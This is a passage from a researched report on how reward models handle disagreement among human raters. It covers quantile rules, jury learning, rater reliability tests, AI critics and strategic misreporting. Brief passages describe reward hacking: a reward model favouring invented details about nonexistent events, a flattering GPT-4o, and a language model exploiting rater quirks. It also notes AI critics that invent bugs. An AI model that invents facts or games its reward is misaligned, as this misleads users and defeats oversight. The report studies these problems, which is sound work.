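| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When answers were ranked by the categorical model's 0.01 quantile, the harmful answer came out ahead in 25 of the 187 test pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The improvement came from using the quantile, since the same model's mean did worse than the standard score. A harmful answer to a trick prompt is good by the helpfulness standard and bad by the harmlessness standard, so the model predicts a wide spread of judgments for it, with a very low 0.01 quantile.

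The r² measure was also lower for the mixed data. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The versions differ so much on the same data that r² is useful only for comparing datasets under one version.

The hidden difference in this experiment was between two labeling tasks, not between strict and tolerant raters. Each task supplied about half of the labels, whereas a strict rater may be one in five or one in fifty. In the original data, a reward model could infer the task from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harm. The researchers therefore had to strengthen the effect by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite task. They didn't train a language model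 on the new scores, so the experiment shows only how the reward models ranked existing answers.

### Choosing a quantile

Suppose each of the five raters on the panel gives 0 to any response below their threshold and deducts one point for each point of seriousness above it. The second response has a seriousness of 4, so it gets −2 from the strictest rater, whose threshold is 2, and 0 from everyone else.

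| Response | Scores from the five raters | Lowest | Second-lowest | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Third | −4.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Fourth | −7, −4, −3, −2, −1 | −7 | −4 | −3 | −3.4 |

A reward model that predicted these spreads perfectly would preserve the one objection to the second response, but the objection would affect the language model only if the developer's rule used it. The quantile the developer chooses determines whose threshold applies. Training on the lowest score penalizes any seriousness above 2, the strictest rater's threshold. Training on the second-lowest score penalizes seriousness above 5, and training on the median penalizes it above 6.

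A quantile avoids one fault of the any-flag rule. The lowest score from a panel drops as the panel grows, but the 20th percentile of a predicted spread always refers to the strictest fifth of raters. As under the any-flag rule, though, the strictest raters can be different people for each response. A nurse may set the score for a response that gives a wrong dose, and a rater who dislikes exclamation marks may set it for a cheerful greeting.

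Very low quantiles are also mostly guesswork. Five ratings of a response can't show what the strictest 1% of raters would think of it, so the reward model has to extrapolate from similar responses or from the distribution it assumes. A bell curve can extrapolate badly. For the second response, whose scores have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, it puts the 0.01 quantile at −2.3, close to the strictest rater's −2. But suppose nobody objects to another response and one rater loves it, so its scores are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is again 0.8, and the bell curve puts the 0.01 quantile at −1.5. If all five raters had scored the response 0, the quantile would be 0, so one rater's enthusiasm lowers the estimate by 1.5 points.

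*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also points out that, with yes-or-no labels, an item to which 20% of people object has the same variance as one to which 80% object. A model can therefore predict the variance correctly while badly misjudging how many people object.

A low quantile may be the wrong target for writing, even if the reward model predicts it perfectly. Suppose five readers score a bold metaphor 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3 for quality, and all give a plain sentence a 6. The metaphor has the higher mean, 6.6, but the lowest fifth of its scores is 3, so training on that quantile would favor the plain sentence.

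### Predicting disagreement between real raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested distributional reward models on disagreements between people doing the same task. They released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

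Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Those are the cases in which a discerning rater could have noticed something others missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an ambiguous task influenced over 75% of disagreements. This is a rough estimate, since they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other).

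Standard reward models were about as decisive on pairs that divided raters as on pairs that didn't. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average 80% chance of winning on divisive pairs and 79% on pairs with high agreement. Training on every label instead lowered these figures to 66% and 67%. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent an evenly split vote by giving both responses the same reward, but the models hadn't learned to predict which new pairs would divide people.

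Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance method to let a rater's scores for the two responses be correlated, since someone who finds the responses similar will score them alike. They also used the strength of each preference. Scores less than 0.5 apart count as a tie, scores 0.5 to 1.5 apart as a slight preference, and scores further apart as a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted share of each answer to the share of raters who gave it.

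The strength labels carry information about the spread. Suppose response a is 1 point better on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across raters, 31% will significantly prefer a and fewer than 1% will significantly prefer b. If the standard deviation is 3, those figures become 43% and 20%. Strong votes on both sides indicate real division, which plain choices would record less clearly.

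The table's figures for spotting divisive pairs are the probability that a random divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random pair that raters agreed on. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Training method | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Spotting divisive pairs, MultiPref | Spotting divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
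| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean-and-variance, new loss | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Classifier for scores from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

On MultiPref, the 2023 loss picked the response that raters preferred only slightly more often than chance. The new loss did not reduce accuracy, but the best figure for spotting divisive pairs was a modest 0.65. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but it is a weak basis for a reward that depends on the far end of a predicted spread.

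### Diffusion reward models

A more recent design drops the fixed shapes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that a bell curve has only one peak and that a small set of categories is coarse. Their reward model uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from a random number and refines it into a score over ten steps, guided by the prompt and response. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which form the predicted spread.

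They compared the predictions with HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. On average, the predicted scores would have to move by 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicts the same spread for every response. For correctness ratings, the model beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on two others. The model can predict to some extent which responses people will disagree about, but its predictions are rough.

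Wang and colleagues also report that 28% of responses had separate clusters of helpfulness ratings, which they take as evidence that opinion often has several peaks. But with only three to five ratings per response, gaps (unused scores between used ones) are common even when opinion has one peak. Suppose 10% of all raters would give a response a score of 0, 20% a 1, 40% a 2, 20% a 3 and 10% a 4. Three raters chosen at random would leave a gap 40% of the time. If such gaps count as separate clusters, chance alone could produce the 28%. The model's predictions had several peaks for 63% of the responses that polarized raters, but also for 38% of those on which ratings differed by at most one point.

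The predicted spread helped more in some uses than in others. One rule scored each response by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that is about the 34th percentile, which is much milder than the 0.01 quantile. The rule improved the choice of the best response by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Setting aside the 30% of cases with the most uncertain verdicts helped more, raising accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark. A developer could send those uncertain cases to people, including experts.

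Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to train a language model, which scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Training with two standard reward models gave scores of 73.6 and 71.5. Their reward is usually the mean of the 32 samples, so the gain probably comes from better averages, not from giving strict raters more weight.

### Two camps or unsure raters

A wide predicted spread could mean that raters hold firm and opposite views, or that they are all unsure. A developer might want to protect a minority with firm views, but has no reason to protect hesitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden differences to include a single rater's passing moods, so their method is not designed to separate firm disagreement from uncertainty.

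Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three possible explanations of a 50–50 vote and prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices on a pair can distinguish them.

| What the raters are like | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters who would say "no preference" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
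| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous choices reveal only the first column of percentages, which is the same in every case. Asking some raters the same question twice shows whether there are firm camps, and letting raters abstain reveals missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting part of the disagreement equals twice the gap between the first two columns. It is 1 for two firm camps and 0 in the other cases.

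The same test could reveal a discerning rater. In an earlier example, one rater in five always rejected a flawed response and the other four chose at random, so the clean response won 60% of the vote. Five identical raters who each chose the clean response 60% of the time would produce the same vote. In both cases, two different raters would disagree 48% of the time. But a rater asked twice would change their answer 40% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second.

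An 8-point difference takes many repeated questions to detect, so a developer would have to pool repeats over a whole type of flaw. The proof also assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's stable views. Raters who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make an unsure rater look like one with a firm view. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data. They also note that lasting disagreement isn't necessarily worth preserving, and a stable dislike of exclamation marks would pass their test.

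Some methods that resemble a low quantile measure something other than disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects responses by a lower bound on their estimated reward. The bound accounts for limited data, so it moves toward the estimate as ratings accumulate, even though raters still disagree. *DARC* (2026) describes a proxy for disagreement based on how much a reward model's score changes when a response is reworded in the same style. This measures the reward model's instability, which may not match disagreement between people.

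### Composing a jury

A developer who keeps track of who gave each rating can model the raters individually. The HateXplain classifier with a separate output for each rater was a simple version. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a fuller one for judging whether online comments are toxic. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment, much as a film recommender predicts how a customer would rate a film.
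2. The developer assigns seats on a jury, either to named raters or to groups, such as six women and six men.
3. The system repeatedly fills the seats with random raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. The verdict is the median of those averages.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with the dataset's raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the changed verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' scores with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels. It also predicted the merged labels more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with the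 standard model's 0.41.

Unlike a quantile, a jury can include the nurse and leave out the rater who dislikes exclamation marks. Gordon and colleagues also let the jury vary by subject, for example by seating more jurors who are religious when a comment is about religion. A developer could seat nurses for questions about medicines and copy-editors for prose. But the jury's scores are averaged, so one nurse among twelve jurors has a twelfth of the influence. To give nurses more influence, the developer would have to seat more of them or replace the average with another rule.

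Modeling individual raters also helps when the strictest rater never sees a response. A model of that rater can predict the objection they would have made, provided they have objected to enough similar responses before.

The predictions need a common scale before the developer combines them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden type for each user from that user's comparisons. Because a choice between two responses doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, the learned scores can vary far more for some users than for others, and those users would dominate an average by accident. The paper prevents this by keeping the scores within bounds, but that doesn't establish that everyone cares equally.

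### PluriHarms and personalized prediction

PluriHarms, released in January 2026, is well suited to testing predictions about individuals because every rater judged every item. Li and colleagues started with 5,692 risky requests and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly dangerous. One series began with a request for the legal steps to buy a gun and ended with a request for a guide to smuggling guns. An algorithm then selected 150 of these 62,612 prompts to cover many subjects. The 100 raters all lived in the United States, and the researchers had dropped eight others who failed attention checks.

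Li and colleagues gave language models a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had them predict that rater's scores for the other 50. For comparison, they gave the models the whole group's average scores instead. Shi, Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models and added their own, SubJudge, in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026).

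| Model | Information about the raters | Average error, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The group's average scores | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | A written summary of the rater's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The rater's own scores | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | The rater's own scores | 17.6 |
| Kimi K3 | The rater's own scores | 16.8 |
| SubJudge | The rater's demographic and psychological profile | 16.6 |

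GPT-4.1's error was nearly 6 points lower with personalized predictions than with predictions of the average, mostly because it predicted the average poorly. Shi and colleagues list 20.6 points as the lower limit for predictions of the average, apparently the error that would remain if a model predicted every prompt's true average perfectly. GPT-4.1's personalized predictions beat that limit by only 1 point, and the best newer ones beat it by about 4. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters are inconsistent, so no model could reach zero error.

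SubJudge's result is surprising, since raters' traits explained at most 7% of the variation in scores in Li and colleagues' analysis. Shi and colleagues trained SubJudge on comparisons made by language models, which judged the same prompt for different people and different prompts for the same person. Those judges may have used combinations of traits that the earlier analysis missed. SubJudge's lead over Kimi K3 is well within the margin of error, so a detailed profile and 100 past ratings were about equally useful here.

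The PluriHarms raters judged requests rather than model responses, so the results don't show how well a reward model could predict one person's reaction to a subtly manipulative sentence. The results also come from only 150 English prompts.

### When each rater has given few ratings

A hundred scores per person on shared items will rarely be available. Li and colleagues also tried 10, 20 and 50, and personal scores beat average scores at every size. Choosing the prompts most similar to the new one helped with 10 or 20 scores, but no longer helped by 50. A short history can therefore be useful, at least when it includes something close to the new prompt and the alternative is a poor prediction of the average.

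The other methods have different limitations when ratings are scarce. A model with a separate output for each rater has too little data to learn each one, and the HateXplain study included only raters who had labeled at least 50 posts. A jury model has to fill gaps with judgments from raters who seem similar, but demographic similarity is a poor guide to one person's threshold. Distributional preference learning ignores who gave each rating, so the number of ratings per person doesn't affect it, but it also can't distinguish the nurse from other raters.

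Rare flaws make the shortage worse. If 2% of responses contain a wrong dose, a rater who has judged 50 responses has a 36% chance of never having seen one. The rater's history then holds no evidence about whether they would notice one. A model that relies instead on the other raters, most of whom miss wrong doses, will predict that the nurse would miss them too.

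## Telling a discerning rater from an idiosyncratic one

A nurse who spots a wrong dose, a rater who clicks the wrong button and a rater who dislikes exclamation marks can all leave the same record of one objection and four approvals. A developer who wants to keep only the nurse's objection needs evidence beyond the votes, and four tests can provide some.

| Test | Careless rater | Idiosyncratic rater | Discerning rater |
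| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rater repeats the judgment weeks later | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A second careful rater finds the flaw independently | Rarely | Rarely, unless the taste is common | Sometimes |
| Tolerant raters agree once someone points the flaw out | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
| The objection predicts a later outcome | No | No | Yes, if the flaw has a measurable effect |

### Asking the same rater again

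Retesting can identify careless raters. Suppose a careless rater flags 10% of responses at random, while the nurse recognizes a wrong dose 90% of the time. If each sees a flagged response again after forgetting it, the careless rater repeats the flag 10% of the time and the nurse 90%. One repeated flag therefore makes the odds that a rater is like the nurse rather than careless nine times higher. But a rater with a stable quirk would also repeat their flags.

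Researchers rarely run this test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found it reported in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research. Cost is one reason. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls retesting slow and expensive, and warns that the extra work can make tired raters careless or less demanding.

Raters who change their answers aren't always being careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided each myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its causal function. The divisions stayed much the same, but the labels changed systematically. The expert went through nearly the same sequence of functions, but started it one step apart. This was only one person, but it suggests that a retest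 should ask raters where the flaw is as well as whether the response is flawed. A rater who marks the same sentence twice but gives different verdicts has probably noticed something and is unsure how much it matters.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines a rater's agreement with themselves and their average agreement with others into one reliability score. That score would penalize the nurse for disagreeing with people who miss wrong doses. A developer looking for discerning raters should keep the two figures separate, because raters who agree with themselves but not with others need their objections tested further. Dropping everyone who fails a retest could also change how strict the panel is, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters shifted the average rating.

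### Finding a second objector

If a second careful rater finds the same flaw without seeing the first objection, that is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but a second rater's failure to object is only weak evidence against it. In the earlier example, each rater noticed a real flaw 30% of the time and objected to a clean response 5% of the time. A second objection therefore multiplies the odds of a real flaw by 6, while the lack of one multiplies them by 0.74. A developer should ask several people, preferably with relevant training, before concluding that nobody else sees the flaw.

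Agreement statistics can hide this kind of confirmation. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the others. All three agreed on 39% of items, down from 62% in the previous round, when all three raters were experienced. The paper suggests that the newcomer caused the drop.

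The published figures imply that the newcomer flagged between 84 and 94% of the items that each colleague flagged, compared with the 67% expected by chance. The two experienced raters each flagged fewer than half of the items that the other did. The newcomer therefore looks more like a strict rater than a careless one. But the newcomer was alone in objecting to more than a quarter of the items, and we can't tell from the votes whether those objections were right.

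Two raters with the same training can also share a quirk, so a second objector with a different background is more convincing.

### Pointing out the flaw

Tolerant raters may have missed a flaw, or they may have seen it and not minded. Showing them the objection can help show which. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Writers upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three people upheld 82.8%. Many of those reasons supported labels that several people had chosen, so a lone objector would probably persuade others less often.

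People can also accept a bad reason. One text said newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. A participant decided this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, although a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. The participant later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested longer discussions. Up to six people scored 52 critiques of mostly philosophical arguments on scales from 0 to 1. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps between their scores shrank to 0.3 or less. The three that remained large concerned how to interpret a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the original argument had already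 allowed for the objection.

Rereading alone may explain much of this convergence. Cooper double-checked most of her own scores before the discussions, and their average distance from the group's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. To test whether an objection persuades people, a developer therefore needs a control group that rereads the response without seeing the objection.

### Do written critiques help?

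Language models can write critiques cheaply enough for raters to see one with every response, but raters may accept its claims uncritically. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, so their agreement with a critique is only modest evidence that the critique is right.

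The kind of AI help raters get affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In a later round with more practiced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than having no help.

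When only one rater objects, this suggests showing the tolerant raters the suspect sentence and the relevant page of a drug reference, without telling them "this is dangerous".

Recent AI critics miss flaws more often than they invent them, at least on problems with checkable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on puzzles and programming problems, with one model proposing an answer and another checking it. The published error rates imply that the checkers accepted between 22 and 53% of the wrong answers but objected to only 1 to 5% of the right ones. On the puzzles, nearly all the wrongly accepted answers got through because the checker adopted the proposer's rule and reran its examples without testing the rule independently. So if a nurse objects to a response and an AI critic finds no flaw in it, that is little reason to dismiss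 the nurse's objection.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI study, is the closest to ordinary reward training. The researchers took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless" and had their model, CriticGPT, look for problems. When it reported one, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

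The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice flaws, because CriticGPT also selected the answers for review and probably chose worse ones. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms, since CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A developer can measure how often raters accept false criticisms by mixing in invented ones. If tolerant raters accept 80% of criticisms known to be right and 30% of invented ones, one rater's agreement multiplies the odds that a criticism is right by only about 2.7.

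### Outcomes and planted flaws

An outcome is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A pharmacist can confirm that a dose was wrong, and a program can crash. Most responses have no such outcome, but a developer can plant flaws instead. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, so the researchers knew what each bug was. CriticGPT then caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

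Planting wrong doses in otherwise good responses would similarly show which raters notice them. But somebody must already recognize a flaw to plant it, so this can't test whether a rater notices problems nobody else has thought of. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than the bugs raters had found in ordinary responses.

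### A rater who hates "Hope this helps!"

Suppose one rater always marks down responses that end with "Hope this helps!" Retesting the rater next month or planting the phrase in more responses would show only that the dislike is stable. Even if another rater objects independently, the two could just share an irritation.

Pointing out the phrase to the other raters is more useful. If they reply that they saw it and don't mind, the objection is probably idiosyncratic. They may answer differently after reading 20 responses in a row that all end this way, because a harmless phrase can become tiresome when repeated. In that case, the strict rater was early to notice a real flaw, which is the repetition. The developer should penalize frequent use of the phrase but not a single use.

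An experiment could randomly include or omit the phrase and compare users' reactions. If about half of users approve of a response, reliably detecting a drop of one percentage point would take roughly 39,000 users in each group. Even then, approval is an imperfect measure, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

If the objection fails these tests, the developer can ignore it and still use the rater's other judgments, since the rater may be excellent at spotting factual errors. Coyne notes that developers must decide whether to remove raters who give many unexpected answers, and that technical reports often explain such decisions only partly or not at all.

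### Relying on a few people

Giving a discerning rater extra weight makes the result depend more on that person's quirks. A standard formula from survey statistics measures this dependence:

effective panel size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

A panel with one rater at weight 5 and five at weight 1 has an effective size of 10² ÷ 30, or 3.3. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, their weighted average is as noisy as the plain average of 3.3 people. If they make the same mistakes, the effective size is lower. The extra weight may still be worthwhile if the first rater makes smaller errors.

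The formula also applies when some people rate more than others. If one of 100 raters supplies 30% of the ratings and the others share the rest equally, the effective panel size is only 10.5. Collecting more ratings from the same people in the same proportions won't raise it, because a person's quirks don't average out across their own ratings.

A developer who estimates each rater's strictness faces a different problem: a few harsh scores may be chance. *Partial pooling* moves each estimate toward the group's average, and moves it further when there is less data. The share of a rater's observed deviation that remains is:

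share kept = between-rater variance ÷ (between-rater variance + within-rater variance ÷ number of ratings)

Suppose raters' true strictness has a variance of 1, and each rater's scores have a variance of 4 around their own level. With five ratings, a rater's estimated deviation from average strictness is 1 ÷ (1 + 4/5), or 56%, of the observed deviation. A rater who scored responses 2 points more harshly than average is therefore estimated to be 1.1 points stricter than average. With 100 ratings, the share rises to 96% and the estimate to 1.9 points.

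Partial pooling protects against noise, but after 100 ratings it keeps almost all of a stable quirk. It also doesn't distinguish a quirk from discernment. If raters rarely differ about a kind of flaw, the between-rater variance for that flaw might be only 0.1, and pooling would keep just 71% of a rater's deviation even after 100 ratings. The nurse's unusual reaction to wrong doses would shrink as much as another rater's reaction to "Hope this helps!"

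### How training exploits a quirk

Training magnifies a quirk like any other small difference in reward. Suppose one of five raters likes "Hope this helps!" and adds a point for it, raising the average reward by 0.2. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would take the phrase from 30% of responses to 76%. If the rater instead deducted a point, it would fall to 5.5%. The dislike still leaves the model many alternatives, whereas the liking puts the same phrase in most responses.

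*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to find such preferences before training a language model. One model lists features that a reward model might score highly, and others rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing little else. The researchers then check whether the reward model scores the versions with the feature higher and whether a strong language model, acting as judge, rates them lower.

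One study used paired rewrites to test Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time. The model gave significantly higher rewards to Python debugging answers that ended with "Hope this helps!", although the judge showed no significant preference against them. On political questions, it gave higher rewards to answers with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that had never happened, invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. The study doesn't trace these preferences to particular raters, and some may come from the way the reward model was trained. But a developer could use the same paired rewrites to check whether one rater's objection has affected the reward.

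Standard validation can miss a rater's quirk because it holds out ratings instead of raters. In *PrefMoE*, for example, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on crowdsourced comparisons, which they split 90/10 for training and validation. If such a split is random and one rater made 1,000 comparisons, about 100 of them end up in the validation set. A reward model that has learned that rater's quirk then appears more accurate.

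Holding out all of a rater's judgments avoids this. The developer trains the reward model on some people's ratings and tests it on others'. While the language model is being trained, the held-out raters also compare its new responses with earlier ones. If the reward keeps rising but these raters stop preferring the new responses, the model may be exploiting a quirk or another error in the reward.

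A developer can also leave out each rater in turn and see what changes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this for a simpler result, the rate at which people preferred outputs designed to be better. The rate was 66.9% with all raters and stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% whichever one the researchers removed, so the result didn't depend on any one person. If removing one rater eliminated the penalty for "Hope this helps!", the developer would know that the penalty depended on that rater.

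The penalty for wrong doses could also vanish when the nurse is removed. If the held-out raters all miss wrong doses, they will see no benefit from a reward model that penalizes those errors. Validation on new raters shows when a reward model depends on one person, and it works best when the held-out group includes another nurse or sees the reason for each objection before judging.

### Deliberate misreporting

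Some raters may give false answers to influence the model. Paid raters seldom have much to gain from this, but users, companies and political campaigners might. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count implicit in pooled comparisons gives raters a reason to lie. In an earlier example, the discerning rater made a charming response lose by honestly ranking it below four dull ones, and a dishonest rater could do the same to any popular response.

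*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how a rater can manipulate a method that maximizes total satisfaction. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The dishonest rater gains 0.25, and the other loses 0.5. The paper also proves that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, and that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated too.

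A method is *strategy-proof* if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k raters can produce a model that achieves only 1/k of the satisfaction the best possible model would, or a fifth with five raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategy-proof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

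Their alternative estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature. Under added assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each supplies more comparisons. But if only one rater in five cares about a feature, its median value is zero. The method approaches the best average result only when the median is close to the mean, and the two are far apart for a flaw that one rater strongly dislikes and four don't notice.

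*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters gain nothing by exaggerating if they can report only which of two responses they prefer and the developer settles each choice by a separate vote. *Random dictatorship*, which decides each choice as a randomly selected rater would, is also strategy-proof. The paper proves that pooled training behaves like random dictatorship when raters choose without noise and the model later faces the same kinds of two-way choices. In practice, training searches a much wider range of responses for a high score, so a rater can still gain by dishonestly ranking a rival response low.

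Random dictatorship also has an unlimited worst-case loss, which occurs when a few people care intensely and most mildly prefer the opposite. A nurse outnumbered by people who like a confident wrong answer is in that position. The loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, where such intense minorities did not generally arise. They could arise when a flaw is rare and only experts notice it.

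Another option is to pay raters for honest opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes schemes that do this when nobody can check the truth. The simplest pays raters for giving the same answer as someone else, which would encourage the nurse to stay silent. A more complex scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict others' answers and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. It could reward several nurses who raise a concern that most raters didn't expect, but a lone nurse would gain much less.

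### How exposed each rule is

The table compares the rules on a panel of five, except where it mentions a larger pool.

| Rule | Effect of one rater's quirk | What one dishonest rater can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | None, unless the others split two to two | Decide two-to-two splits |
| Average score | One fifth of the rater's deviation | Move the mean by up to 20 points out of 100 |
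| Pooled comparisons | One fifth of the votes | Rank a rival below worse responses |
| Any-flag rule | The full penalty | Veto any response |
| Expert weighting | In proportion to the rater's weight | Decide every label, if their weight exceeds everyone else's combined |
| MaxMin over groups | Diluted within the rater's group, but large if the group is small | Make their group appear worse off |
| Low quantile of a large pool's predicted scores | Little, unless enough raters share the quirk | Little alone, but a coordinated group could set the score |
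| Jury chosen by the developer | None if the developer leaves the rater out, otherwise one juror's share | Distort one juror's predicted scores |

Of these rules, expert weighting and a chosen jury can treat the nurse differently from the rater with the quirk, but only once the developer knows which is which.

The any-flag rule becomes much safer if a lone flag starts an investigation instead of setting the label, as it did in Norwegian breast-cancer screening. Investigating every flag separately would be a lot of work, because in the earlier example with five raters and flaws in 10% of responses, about 22% of responses receive exactly one flag. If raters give a reason with each flag, the developer can group the flags and test each type of objection on a sample. One investigation of "Hope this helps!" could then settle thousands of flags, and the developer would investigate the same rater's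 warnings about wrong doses separately.

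## Who has a claim to set the threshold

A developer can test whether an objection points to a real flaw. The test doesn't settle how serious a flaw must be before the developer trains it away, because raters who have all seen the flaw may still tolerate different amounts of it. Four arguments support different answers.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
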